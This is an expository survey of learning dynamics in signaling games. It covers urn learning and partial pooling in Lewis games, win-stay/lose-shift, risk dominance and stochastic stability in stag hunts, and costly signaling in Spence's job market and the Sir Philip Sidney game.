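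None of Barrett's runs with equally likely states ended at a success rate below 1/2, and he conjectured that this holds for all Lewis games with at least as many signals as states. The theorem disproves this. With five states and five signals, one state can use four of the signals while the other four states share the fifth. This graph has a success rate of 2/5 and meets the conditions of the theorem, so learners end there with positive probability, though the probability is presumably very small.

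### Four remedies

**Spare signals.** Adding signals beyond the number of states makes partial pooling much rarer. Barrett ran each combination 200 times for a million rounds:

| | As many signals as states | One spare signal | Two spare signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 12.0% failed | 1.5% | 0% |
| 4 states | 18.5% failed | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Two states remain pooled only if the other states come to use every other signal first. Each spare signal gives one of the pooled states another chance to get its own signal, so pooling becomes less likely. It is still possible, since the theorem of Hu and colleagues also applies when there are more signals than states. With three states and five signals, for example, two states can share one signal while the third uses the other four.

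*How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2021) simulates groups of six senders and six receivers that use urn learning in a game with two states. The groups learned fastest with four signals, and more slowly with two or twenty.

When there are fewer signals than states, learners usually do about as well as the signals allow. In all 200 of Barrett's runs with three states and two signals, the success rate approached 2/3, the highest possible. Barrett also simulated two senders who observed the same four states but had only two signals each, with a receiver who could tell the senders apart. Most pairs of senders developed a code in which the combination of their signals identified the state, but 26.9% of runs failed, slightly more than with one sender and four signals.

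**Punishment for failure.** In ordinary urn learning, failures don't change the urns. Barrett also tried removing balls of the drawn types after a failed round, but always kept at least one ball of each type in every urn. If a success adds *a* balls and a failure removes *b*, the number of balls for a link grows only if the link succeeds in more than a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the rounds that use it.

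| Balls added after success / removed after failure | Success rate needed for growth | 4 states: runs above 0.8 | 8 states: runs above 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 4 / 1 | 1/5 | 89.1% | |
| 3 / 1 | 1/4 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 / 1 | 1/3 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 / 1 | 1/2 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 1 / 2 | 2/3 | 76.0% | |

Suppose two states share a signal and the receiver guesses the first state 70% of the time. The players then succeed in 30% of the rounds where the second state occurs. Under the 2/1 rule, the sender's urn for that state loses balls on average until it is nearly back to its starting condition and she tries other signals again.

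Punishment starts to do harm when it requires a higher success rate than players can reach while a convention is still forming. With eight states, players who are guessing succeed in one round out of eight, and if failures count as much as successes, they unlearn most links before they can build on them. Among the ratios of punishment to reward that Barrett tried, the best was 1 for four states and 1/2 for eight. With four states, a ratio of 2 gave slightly worse results than no punishment. With eight states, a ratio of 1 was already much worse than no punishment, and 19.5% of the runs ended with a success rate below 1/2, which never happened without punishment. A learner would therefore need to know roughly how many states there are to choose the right ratio.

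Barrett's most reliable remedy for partial pooling was random memory. After every round, he multiplied the weight of each type of ball in every urn by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. With three, four and eight states, all 100 runs approached a success rate of 1 within a million rounds. In the four-state game, 33% of runs still had a success rate below 0.8 after 100,000 rounds, 1% after 160,000 and none after 200,000. With factors between 0.95 and 1.05, learning took longer, but none of the 100 runs was still failing after 10 million rounds.

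The disturbance works because it grows with the urns. In ordinary urn learning, each added ball matters less as the urns fill, so the players settle somewhere on the square. When the random factors apply to the whole stock, the players keep drifting and can reach an edge, where a signal falls out of use and can come to be used for the neglected state. Random errors in the signals alone did not help in Barrett's simulations, because they stay the same size while the urns grow.

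Fixing the size of the urns also keeps learning from slowing down. Barrett held them at 3,000 balls by removing a ball whenever he added one, and occasionally replaced a random ball. With a 10% chance of replacement per round, all runs of the three-state game found the right convention, but the success rate stayed at about 0.85. At 5% it was 0.92, and at 1% it was 0.98, though learning was slower.

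**Considering one signal at a time.** The philosophers' urn model gives the sender one urn for each state, and nothing in the urn for state 1 discourages her from using the same signal in state 2. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, turns the urns around. The sender has one urn for each signal, holding balls for states. Each round goes as follows:

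1. The sender observes the state and draws a ball from the urn for signal 1. If the ball matches the state, she sends signal 1. Otherwise she puts it back and draws from the urn for signal 2, and so on. If no ball matches, she stays silent and the round ends without a payoff.
2. The receiver has one urn for each act, holding balls for signals, and goes through the acts in the same way until a ball matches the signal.
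3. After a success, the sender adds a ball for the state to the urn of the signal she used, and the receiver adds a ball for the signal to the urn of the act.

Reinforcing a signal in one state now makes the sender less likely to use it in the others. Once the urn for signal 1 holds almost only balls for state 3, she will rarely use signal 1 in any other state, so signal 1 can't become ambiguous. Synonyms also become unlikely, because in state 3 she almost never gets as far as the urn for signal 2.

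Shearer states that this rule reaches a signaling system with probability 1 for any number of states, with any probabilities. The printed proofs establish less, because both theorems assume that the process converges, in the sense that every share of balls tends to 0 or 1, and the final step, which excludes flawed conventions, appears in full only for two states. Shearer says the same proof works in general but has many more terms. His simulations support the claim. Of 10,000 runs of a five-state game in which one state had a probability of only 1.3%, 99.1% had a success rate above 99.9% after 10 million rounds. By contrast, Barrett's urn learners never found a signaling system in a three-state game whose rarest states had a probability of 10%. The comparison is not quite fair, since Shearer's players can stay silent and go through the signals and acts in a fixed order.

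### Conventions among people

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) tested these predictions on students in groups of twelve, six senders and six receivers. A computer randomly paired senders with receivers each round, then showed each pair the state, signal and act. The symbols and instructions were abstract, because mentioning communication might have made coordination easier. In two-state games, players had 60 rounds to find a convention, and one state had a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Groups quickly developed conventions when the two states were equally likely. They were less likely to do so when there were three states or when one state was more likely than the other, as the theory predicts.

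Earlier experiments by Andreas Blume and colleagues found that people quickly reach signaling systems in games with three states. Bruner and colleagues point out that those players could see the complete history of play, and that the signals themselves made some conventions stand out.

Cochran and Barrett varied the number of signals in a game with two equally likely states, again with groups of twelve and usually 60 rounds. The groups approached a full convention in seven of eight sessions with two signals, six of eight with three, and five of eight with six. Eight sessions per condition are too few to show that extra signals hurt, but there is no sign that they help, as they do for urn learners in larger games. With six signals, receivers have the harder task, because they have to remember signals that only one sender uses. Most senders settled on a single signal for each state, and synonyms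 arose because different senders chose different ones.

Some of the failures came from how individual players behaved. In one session, several senders kept using incompatible conventions, and the group succeeded in only 53% of rounds. Even successful groups rarely reached 100%, because a few players forgot, experimented or refused to change.

People established firm conventions much faster than urn learners, which needed a few thousand rounds in Cochran and Barrett's simulations of the same groups. Cochran and Barrett conclude that people tend to use a simpler rule, win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. Each player keeps one response to each state or signal and changes it only after a certain number of failures in a row. That number is the player's inertia. The rule keeps no running total of past successes, so players don't build up the very large totals that keep urn learners in partial pooling.

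*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) includes a proof that two players following this rule reach a signaling system with probability 1 whenever the numbers of states, signals and acts are equal, except in the two-state game when both players change after a single failure. In that case, they can keep changing at the same time, and they never find a signaling system unless they start in one. In all other cases, a sequence of events with positive probability leads from any pair of strategies to a signaling system, and the players stay there because they never fail.

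Inertia above 1 helps break up partial pooling. Suppose states 1 and 2 share a signal, and the receiver always responds with act 1. State 2 fails every time, so the sender's count of failures for that state keeps rising, while the receiver's count for the shared signal resets to zero whenever state 1 occurs. The sender therefore tends to change first, moving state 2 to a different signal and keeping the working link for state 1. Too much inertia slows learning, because players hold on to responses that don't work. In simulations, the fastest learners had an inertia of about 3 with two states, 6 with five states and 8 with ten.

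People do not follow the rule exactly. When they change their response, they tend to choose one that keeps different states on different signals, whereas the basic rule picks at random. Barrett also simulated a more elaborate rule, which Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Ido Erev had fitted to human choices in other experiments. Under this rule, players slowly forget past rewards and measure each new one against a reference point that moves with experience. With three states, all 617 runs reached a success rate above 0.99, but 5% of runs failed when he gave the players weaker initial habits.

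Win-stay/lose-shift does badly when there are fewer signals than states. With three states and two signals, the players must fail in at least one state, so they keep changing their responses forever. Cochran and Barrett ran this game in twelve sessions, four of them extended to 90 rounds. Participants had difficulty establishing conventions, which Cochran and Barrett count as evidence that people use win-stay/lose-shift. Urn learners, who ignore their failures, settle on the best available convention in the same game.

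## A safe convention against a better one

Learners in a Lewis game can stay in a poor equilibrium because nothing pushes them out of it. They can also settle on a poor convention because it is safer. This happens when communication takes effort on both sides and one side's effort is wasted unless the other also makes an effort.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In this invented game, a prover can back up an answer with a checkable proof or make a bare claim. A verifier can read what the prover sends or ignore it and decide some other way. If the prover sends a proof and the verifier reads it, each gets 4. If the prover makes a bare claim and the verifier ignores it, each gets 3. If only one of them makes the effort to prove or read, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.

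| | Verifier reads | Verifier ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Prover gives a proof | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Prover makes a claim | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria. Games with this payoff structure are called stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two ways of comparing such equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than the other equilibria do, so here it is proof and reading. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice. In a game with two players and two actions, you find it as follows:

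- At the better convention, a player who deviates alone gets 3 instead of 4 and loses 1. The two players' losses multiply to 1 × 1 = 1.
- At the safe convention, a player who deviates alone gets 0 instead of 3 and loses 3. The losses multiply to 3 × 3 = 9.
- The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, so here it is claim and ignoring.

If a share p of provers give proofs, a verifier earns 4p on average by reading and 3 by ignoring, so reading is better only if p is above 3/4. A verifier who thinks proofs and claims are equally likely expects 2 from reading and should choose to ignore. The same calculation applies to a prover who doesn't know whether anyone will read the proof. In general, if a matched effort gains g over the safe option and a wasted effort loses l, the effort is worthwhile only if more than l/(l + g) of the other side makes it too. If wasted effort here earned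 2.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 3/4 to 1/3, and the better convention would also be the risk-dominant one.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, because their players reason about the game before they play it. For players who learn by trial and error, the starting point matters. Let x be the share of provers who give proofs and y the share of verifiers who read. The replicator dynamics are

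dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 3), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 3).

The curve x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y), excluding the line x = y, separates the two basins of attraction. The safe convention's basin covers (1 + 3π/4)/4 of all starting points, or about 84%, leaving 16% for the better convention. For two individuals who adjust their probabilities by equal gradient steps, the dividing line is x + y = 3/2, and one in eight starting points leads to the better convention. In both cases, learners who start at even odds end at the safe convention.

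### Counting mistakes

The basins determine where learners end up if they never make mistakes. Occasional mistakes can move a population from one convention to the other, so we also need to know where it spends most of its time.

Suppose that ten provers and ten verifiers take turns, with each side replying to what the other did last. Provers give proofs only if more than three quarters of the verifiers read, and verifiers read only if more than three quarters of the provers gave proofs. Each player has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If three provers at the better convention make bare claims by mistake, only 70% have given proofs, so the verifiers stop reading, and on the next turn the provers stop giving proofs. To leave the safe convention, eight players on one side must make a mistake at the same time.

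The population leaves the better convention when at least three of ten players err together, which happens about once in 8,800 turns. It leaves the safe convention only when at least eight err together, about once in 2 × 10¹⁴ turns, so it spends almost all its time there. Rarer mistakes strengthen this result. If ε is the mistake rate, the probability of leaving the better convention is of order ε³ and the probability of leaving the safe one is of order ε⁸. The ratio of the second to the first goes to zero as ε does, so only the safe convention is stochastically stable. In a large population, a quarter of one side must err to leave the better convention and three quarters to leave the safe one.

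Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) introduced this kind of analysis in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, for a finite population in which mutations can occur in every period. They found that ongoing mutation drastically reduces the set of equilibria that can last. In coordination games with two strategies, the population plays the risk-dominant equilibrium almost all the time if mutation is rare enough. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion the same year for players who respond to a sample of past play. In his model, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes it, a convention is a state in which everyone has played their part of an equilibrium for as long as anybody remembers. Random mistakes lead the players to spend almost all their time in some conventions and almost none in the others.

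### How long the wait is

The prediction concerns the very long run, and the wait grows quickly with the population. With the same 1% mistake rate:

| Players per side | Mistakes needed to leave the better convention | Average wait in turns | Mistakes needed to leave the safe convention | Average wait in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8,800 | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 5 | 7 × 10⁵ | 16 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
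| 50 | 13 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 38 | 9 × 10⁶⁴ |

With 50 players on each side, a population that starts at the better convention will stay there for any period that matters, even though the theory predicts the safe convention because it is stochastically stable.

Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be short if players deal only with their neighbors. Suppose provers and verifiers alternate around a ring, and each chooses one action for both neighbors. A prover with one neighbor who reads and one who ignores gets 4 + 0 = 4 from giving proofs and 3 + 3 = 6 from making claims. If a single verifier stops reading by mistake, the provers on either side switch to claims, the verifiers beyond them stop reading, and the safe convention spreads around the ring. With 100 provers and 100 verifiers, this takes about 100 turns. A single mistake in the other direction doesn't spread, because a prover gives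 proofs only if both neighbors read. Any stretch of players giving and reading proofs therefore shrinks from both ends.

### Objections to the prediction

The counting argument depends on assumptions about mistakes, matching and learning, and changing any of them can reverse the prediction.

**Mistakes may be rarer in some states than in others.** The counting argument gives every player the same mistake rate at every convention. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that this makes little sense if mistakes represent experiments, since players who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. In their example, two players earn 8 each at the better convention and 6 each at the other. If they mismatch, the player who chose the better convention's action gets 0 and the other gets 4. Leaving the better convention takes mistakes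 by 40% of the population, and leaving the other takes 60%, so equal mistake rates favor the lower-paying convention. But if the mistake rate is ε in the basin of the lower-paying convention and ε^α in the basin of the better one, the better convention prevails in a large population whenever α exceeds 60/40, or 3/2.

In the proof-and-reading game, the corresponding threshold is 3. If the ten players on each side err 1% of the time at the safe convention and one time in a million at the better one, the population is about 37 times less likely to leave the better convention on a given turn than to leave the safe one, so it spends 97% of its time giving and reading proofs.

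Bergin and Lipman prove that if mistake rates can vary freely between states, suitably small rates can produce any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes. The selection therefore comes entirely from restrictions on how the rates vary, and the restriction that matters is that they all go to zero equally fast. For example, if mistakes at the better convention are always 1,000 times rarer than at the safe one, the long-run prediction doesn't change, because the factor of 1,000 stays fixed while ε goes to zero.

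It isn't clear how realistic mistake rates would vary. Players who experiment out of dissatisfaction do so more at the safe convention, which favors the better one. But if players take more care to avoid mistakes that lose them more, which Bergin and Lipman also consider reasonable, this favors the safe convention, where a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 3, compared with 1 at the better convention. They also cite work by Lawrence Blume in which players experiment less in states they have visited often, so whichever convention they happen to visit early can become permanent.

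How players are matched can affect which equilibrium they reach. In the models above, players respond to how a strategy does against the whole population. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) instead models players who meet randomly drawn partners and move toward the strategy with the higher realized average payoff. In symmetric coordination games with two strategies, this selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium even if the other one is risk-dominant. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* compares this result with that of Mailath and colleagues, whose model differs in how players meet.

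Applied to the proof-and-reading game with ten players a side, the mechanism works like this:

1. At the safe convention, one prover gives a proof by mistake and one verifier reads by mistake. If they happen to meet, both earn 4 while everyone else earns 3.
2. The other provers see that proofs earned more than claims and start giving proofs. The verifiers see that reading earned more than ignoring and start reading.
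3. To get back to the safe convention, enough proofs must go unread to bring their average payoff below 3. With ten players a side, this takes at least four mistakes, and the number grows with the population.

At a 1% mistake rate, a lucky pair of mistakes occurs roughly once in a thousand rounds, consistent with Robson and Vega-Redondo's finding that convergence is relatively fast. Long waiting times are therefore much less of a problem for this rule than for the best-reply rule.

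**Dissatisfied players may explore more.** Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, build this into a learning rule. Each player has a belief about how the others play and responds to it almost optimally. After a long stretch of rounds, called an epoch, the player may compare the belief with what the others actually did:

- If a statistical test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random.
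- If the belief passes, the player may still draw a new one, with probability ξ^f(U), where ξ is a small number, U is the payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function. The higher the payoff, the less likely the player is to explore.

They prove that the stochastically stable states of this process are approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest value of f(U) among the players. If f is the same for everybody, the rule selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player. One of their examples is a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the proof-and-reading game (4, 0, 3 and 3). With f(U) = U, the worst-off player gets 4 at the better convention and 3 at the safe one, so the players spend most of their time at the better one. If ξ = 0.1, a player whose belief passes the test explores with probability 1/10,000 at the better convention and 1/1,000 at the safe one.

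Risk dominance no longer matters because one exploration is enough to upset either convention. The explorer's new behavior contradicts the other players' beliefs, so they draw new beliefs too, and the search starts again. The conventions differ only in how likely that first exploration is.

If the players prefer different equilibria, the rule can favor the player who is harder to satisfy. Yang and Wu consider a game in which two players want to coordinate, but one outcome gives them payoffs of 2 and 1 and the other gives them 1 and 2. If both players use f(U) = U, both outcomes are stochastically stable. If player 2 instead uses f(U) = U − 0.1, and so explores a little more, only player 2's preferred outcome is stochastically stable.

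**Players may change together.** Stochastic stability counts independent mistakes, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that this can give unrealistic predictions when players can act as a coalition. In the proof-and-reading game, a prover and a verifier who always deal with each other gain 1 each by switching together to the better convention. If they meet partners at random, however, a coalition's members gain only if it includes more than three quarters of the provers and more than three quarters of the verifiers.

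### Stag hunts in the laboratory

The safe convention does win in experiments with people, especially in large groups. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with the player's own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10. In the first round, 31% of the players chose 7. By the tenth, 72% chose 1. By contrast, most fixed pairs reached the efficient outcome, in which both players chose 7. Choosing a high number is less risky in a pair because only one other person can bring the lowest number down.

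In 2001, Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three stag hunts played by groups of eight people in changing pairs. In all three games, both players got 45 at the better convention, and the risky action paid only if more than 80% of the others chose it. The games differed in how much a player lost by giving the wrong reply:

| | Risky action against risky / safe | Safe action against risky / safe |
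|---|---|---|
| Strong incentive | 45 / 0 | 35 / 40 |
| Medium incentive | 45 / 0 | 40 / 20 |
| Weak incentive | 45 / 0 | 42 / 12 |

Groups with a stronger incentive were more likely to settle on the safe convention and got there faster. The threshold of 80% is the same in all three games, so it can't explain the difference. The learning rules in the first section respond to payoff differences, so they would also move faster in the games where those differences are larger.

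Talking beforehand can help players reach the better outcome of a stag hunt. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1992 that players nearly always reached it when both could announce what they intended to do, and did so less reliably when only one could.

### Why Lewis games are different

In a Lewis game with two equally likely states, total pooling also gives a lower payoff than communication, but it isn't safe in the way that claim and ignoring are, because a receiver loses nothing by acting on an uninformative signal. Suppose everyone pools and a single sender starts using S1 (state 1→A, state 2→B) by mistake. R1, the matching receiver strategy, now does slightly better than ignoring the signals, so every receiver who reconsiders switches to it, and the senders follow. One mistake is therefore enough to leave pooling, while leaving a signaling system requires half of one side to switch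 to the opposite convention, so counting mistakes favors the signaling systems.

Huttegger and colleagues simulated finite populations with the Moran process. At each step, one sender strategy and one receiver strategy reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random member of its population. A strategy's chance of reproducing is proportional to the number of individuals using it times its average payoff. Without mutation, the process ends when each population uses a single strategy. With two states and 1,000 individuals per population, more than 98% of runs ended in a signaling system.

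With three states, some runs ended in partial pooling, and the outcome depended on the size of the population:

| Individuals per population | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

The table gives the share of runs that reached a signaling system or came close to one. With mutation, no state of the population is permanent, so Huttegger and colleagues checked each population after an average of 100 replacements per individual and counted it as signaling if its average payoff was above 0.85.

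Small populations do badly without mutation because there are 27 strategies on each side. A population of 100 starts with fewer than four individuals per strategy, and a strategy that dies out by chance can't come back. Mutation brings it back, but also keeps some individuals from following the convention. In the runs that reached signaling, the average payoff was about 0.98 with 1% mutation and 0.905 with 5%.

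In the largest population, 1% mutation hardly helped, probably because the runs were too short. Populations leave the center of the partial pooling square very slowly at that mutation rate, so 100 replacements per individual may not be enough. Christina Pawlowitsch (2007) reached a similar conclusion about finite populations by analysis rather than simulation. According to Huttegger and colleagues, she showed that signaling systems are more stable than partial pooling in a variant of the Moran process where payoffs only weakly affect reproduction.

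### What a small cost changes

Now suppose that in the two-state game, sending different signals in different states lowers a sender's payoff by c, and reading the signals lowers a receiver's payoff by c. Pooling carries no such penalty. At total pooling, a lone S1 sender earns 1/2 − c because nobody reads the signals, and a lone R1 receiver also earns 1/2 − c. Both earn less than the others, so selection removes them, and total pooling now has a basin of attraction of positive size.

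If a share s of senders use S1 and the rest pool, a receiver who reads the signal earns 1/2 + s/2 − c. Reading the signal is better than ignoring it only if s is above 2c, so at least a share 2c of one side must err for the population to leave total pooling. Leaving a signaling system is now easier, because it is enough for a share 1/2 − c of one side to switch to the opposite convention.

| Cost c to each side | Share that must err to leave pooling | Share that must err to leave signaling | Payoff from signaling |
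|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a single player | 50% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 45% | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 40% | 0.90 |
| 1/6 | 33% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 30% | 0.80 |

For costs below 1/6, signaling remains stochastically stable, though a large population that starts at pooling may take a very long time to reach it. Above 1/6, pooling is stochastically stable instead, even though its payoff is only 0.5.

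This happens only if both sides bear a cost. If only receivers bear one, a single receiver who reads by mistake makes S1 strictly better for every sender. Once the senders signal, every receiver gains by reading as long as c is below 1/2. This assumes that senders respond to a very small gain. Learners who adjust gradually may respond so slowly that the lone reader stops reading before enough senders have changed.

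## Costly signals when interests conflict

When sender and receiver want the same thing, as at the end of the previous section, a cost on signaling can only do harm. When the sender gains by misleading the receiver, a cost can keep the signals honest. But learners often don't reach this honest equilibrium, and tend to end up with no communication or with signals that are only partly honest.

### Spence's job market

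Michael Spence introduced the standard example in 1973. A worker is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't see which. The worker can buy a diploma of level e, which costs a less able worker e and an able worker e/2. In this model, education does not make anyone more productive. The employer tries to pay each worker what she is worth and loses the square of the difference if the wage is wrong. Suppose that half the workers are able. The game then has three kinds of equilibrium:

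- **Separating.** Able workers buy a diploma of level e\*, less able workers buy none, and employers pay 2 with the diploma and 1 without. A less able worker who bought one would earn 2 − e\* instead of 1, so she won't if e\* is at least 1. An able worker earns 2 − e\*/2, which is worth it if e\* is at most 2. Any level from 1 to 2 will do.
- **Pooling.** Everyone buys the same level, usually none, and employers pay everyone the average, 1.5.
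- **Mixed.** Able workers always buy the diploma and less able workers sometimes do. At e\* = 0.8, for example, less able workers are indifferent if the diploma brings a wage of 1.8. Employers are right to pay that if 80% of diploma holders are able, which is the case when a quarter of the less able workers buy one. Economists call this a hybrid equilibrium.

In the least-cost separating equilibrium, e\* = 1, less able workers earn 1 and able workers net 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If nobody bought diplomas, everyone would earn 1.5. Only employers gain from honest signaling here, which makes no worker better off and half of them worse off.

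Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, cuts the game down so that he can follow its dynamics. Workers choose among three plans, and employers pay either a flat wage of 1.5 or a graded wage, 2 with the diploma and 1 without. With equal numbers of able and less able workers, the average payoffs, worker first, are:

| | Flat wage | Graded wage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys | 1.5, −0.25 | 1, −0.5 |
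| Only the able buy | 1.5 − e\*/4, −0.25 | 1.5 − e\*/4, 0 |
| Everybody buys | 1.5 − 3e\*/4, −0.25 | 2 − 3e\*/4, −0.5 |

The top left cell is a strict equilibrium at every e\*. If e\* is between 1 and 2, "only the able buy" with graded wages is also a strict equilibrium. If e\* is below 1, less able workers would also buy the diploma, so a mixed equilibrium replaces the honest one. In it, half the workers follow the plan "only the able buy", half follow "everybody buys", and a share e\* of employers pay graded wages.

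### Which equilibria the populations reach

Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that an equilibrium that withstands deviations may still be unlikely to evolve. Wagner therefore followed populations from random starting points under the replicator dynamics and under the best-response dynamics, in which a few players at a time switch to whatever strategy is best at that moment.

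Take an honest diploma of level 1.5. Graded wages pay off for an employer only if more than half the workers follow the honest plan. Buying an honest diploma pays off only if more than e\*/2, or 75%, of employers pay graded wages. Unless the populations start near both thresholds or beyond them, one side gives up before the other has come round, as in the stag hunts of the previous section. The share of starting points that lead to some communication under the best-response dynamics depends heavily on the level of the diploma:

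| Level of the diploma, e\* | Equilibrium with communication | Share of starting points that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mixed | 88% |
| 0.5 | mixed | 69% |
| 0.8 | mixed | about 50% |
| 1.2 | honest | 21% |
| 1.5 | honest | 11% |
| 1.8 | honest | 4% |

The rest end with flat wages and no diplomas. The figures for the mixed equilibrium come from a formula in an earlier version of Wagner's paper, and those for the honest equilibrium follow from the payoff table. Even at the lowest level that keeps diplomas honest, at most a third of starting points lead to the honest equilibrium. For the replicator dynamics, Wagner estimated the shares from 1,000 random starting points at each level, and more of them again led to the mixed equilibrium than to the honest one.

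The mixed equilibrium holds together because each side keeps correcting the other. At e\* = 0.5:

1. If more than half the employers pay graded wages, less able workers gain by buying diplomas, and more of them do.
2. Once fewer than half the workers follow the honest plan, graded wages lose money and employers return to flat wages.
3. Once fewer than half the employers pay graded wages, diplomas no longer pay for less able workers, and they stop buying them.
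4. Diplomas become reliable again, employers go back to graded wages, and the cycle restarts.

Under the best-response dynamics, the populations spiral into the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, the plan "nobody buys" dies out and the rest of the population circles the equilibrium without ever getting closer. Wagner calls this neutrally stable and warns that a small change in the dynamics could send the cycles inward or outward. Huttegger and colleagues report that Huttegger and Zollman proved that a small mutation rate turns the cycles into a spiral toward a point near the equilibrium. In a finite population, chance makes the movement less regular, and simulated populations often swing widely around the predicted shares.

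Wagner also studied a game in which both equilibria were possible. Workers could get a lower diploma, with a level between 0.2 and 0.9, or one of level 1.025, just high enough to deter less able workers. At every level of the lower diploma he tried, more starting points led to the mixed equilibrium than to the honest one.

In the mixed equilibrium at e\* = 0.5, two thirds of diploma holders are able, compared with half of all workers. Yet employers in the reduced game lose 0.25 on average, exactly as they would without diplomas, because both wage policies must do equally well and a flat wage always loses 0.25. This is partly an artifact of the reduced game, since an employer who could pay diploma holders their average productivity, 5/3, would lose only 1/6. Workers are worse off than without diplomas, earning 1.375 instead of 1.5.

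### Begging chicks

Biologists have the same problem with animal signals. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are costly, an idea known as the handicap principle. John Maynard Smith illustrated it in 1991 with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after a soldier and poet who, wounded in battle and thirsty, is said to have passed his water to another wounded man. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe it as a game between a parent and a child:

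- The child is needy with probability p and healthy otherwise, and only the child knows which. It can beg, at a cost c, or stay silent.
- The parent can feed the child, which lowers the parent's own chance of survival from 1 to 1 − d.
- A fed child has a chance of 1, less the cost of begging. Without food, it loses a if needy and b if healthy, where a is greater than b.
- Each player also counts k times the other's survival, since they are related.

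The parent wants to feed only a needy child if ka ≥ d ≥ kb. A healthy child still wants food if b > kd. Begging is honest in equilibrium if it is worth the cost to a needy child but not to a healthy one, that is, if a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

Suppose that a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.3, k = 0.5 and p = 0.25. Honest begging then requires a cost between 0.25 and 0.65. If begging costs only 0.1, healthy children have a reason to beg, and a mixed equilibrium appears:

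| | Silence | Honest begging, c = 0.25 | Mixed equilibrium, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy children who beg | none | all | all |
| Healthy children who beg | none | none | 1/3 |
| Parents who feed a begging child | none | all | 40% |
| Needy children fed | none | all | 40% |
| Child's average payoff | 1 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| Parent's average payoff | 1.25 | 1.244 | 1.225 |

In the mixed equilibrium, half the begging children are healthy, which makes parents indifferent between giving and refusing. Parents give to a begging child 40% of the time. This makes healthy children indifferent between begging and staying silent, because a 40% chance of gaining b − kd = 0.25 is worth 0.1, the cost of begging.

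In both equilibria with begging, the parent does a little worse than if begging had never evolved. Carl Bergstrom and colleagues raised a stronger version of this problem in 1997. As Quanta Magazine (2013) describes it, the cost that keeps signals honest can be so high that both sides would be better off without the signal. That makes it hard to see how the signal could have evolved.

Huttegger and Zollman analyzed the game's replicator dynamics in 2010. Both silence and honest begging are stable, and in most of the cases that matter for costly signaling, silence has the larger basin of attraction. The mixed equilibrium can also attract many starting points, more than honest begging does for comparable parameter values. Because those results covered only particular values, Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 games at random from those in which honest begging is an equilibrium and started each from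 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the games, the basin of honest begging was extremely small. Honest begging did best when its cost was close to the minimum. In a matching sample of games with a mixed equilibrium, that equilibrium was much more likely to evolve, especially when the cost of begging was low but not near zero. When the cost is near zero, the mixed equilibrium lies very close to silence, and populations have trouble reaching it.

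Kane and Zollman then gave the child two begging signals, a high-cost one that could support honesty and a low-cost one that could not. In the vast majority of these games, more populations ended at the mixed equilibrium than at honest begging. The exceptions were games in which even the high-cost signal cost very little and the low-cost one almost nothing. Kane and Zollman compared only these equilibria, and their simulations leave out mutation and chance.

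Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger showed in 2013 that mixed equilibria don't depend on the two players being related. They also occur in models of courtship, for example, and have basins comparable in size to those of the honest equilibria. Field studies, including studies of crowing roosters and begging nestlings, have often failed to find the high costs that the handicap principle requires, though others have found them. One would expect low costs in a mixed equilibrium. Biologists can distinguish a mixed equilibrium from noisy honest signaling by checking whether senders differ in honesty and receivers differ in how readily they respond.

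Observed costs may also be low because a signal only has to be costly for senders who lie. In the job market, a diploma that cost able workers nothing and less able workers more than 1 would separate them just as well, and nobody would bear any cost in equilibrium. The observed cost of an honest signal can therefore be zero. Biologists have proposed several mechanisms in which the cost falls on dishonest signals.

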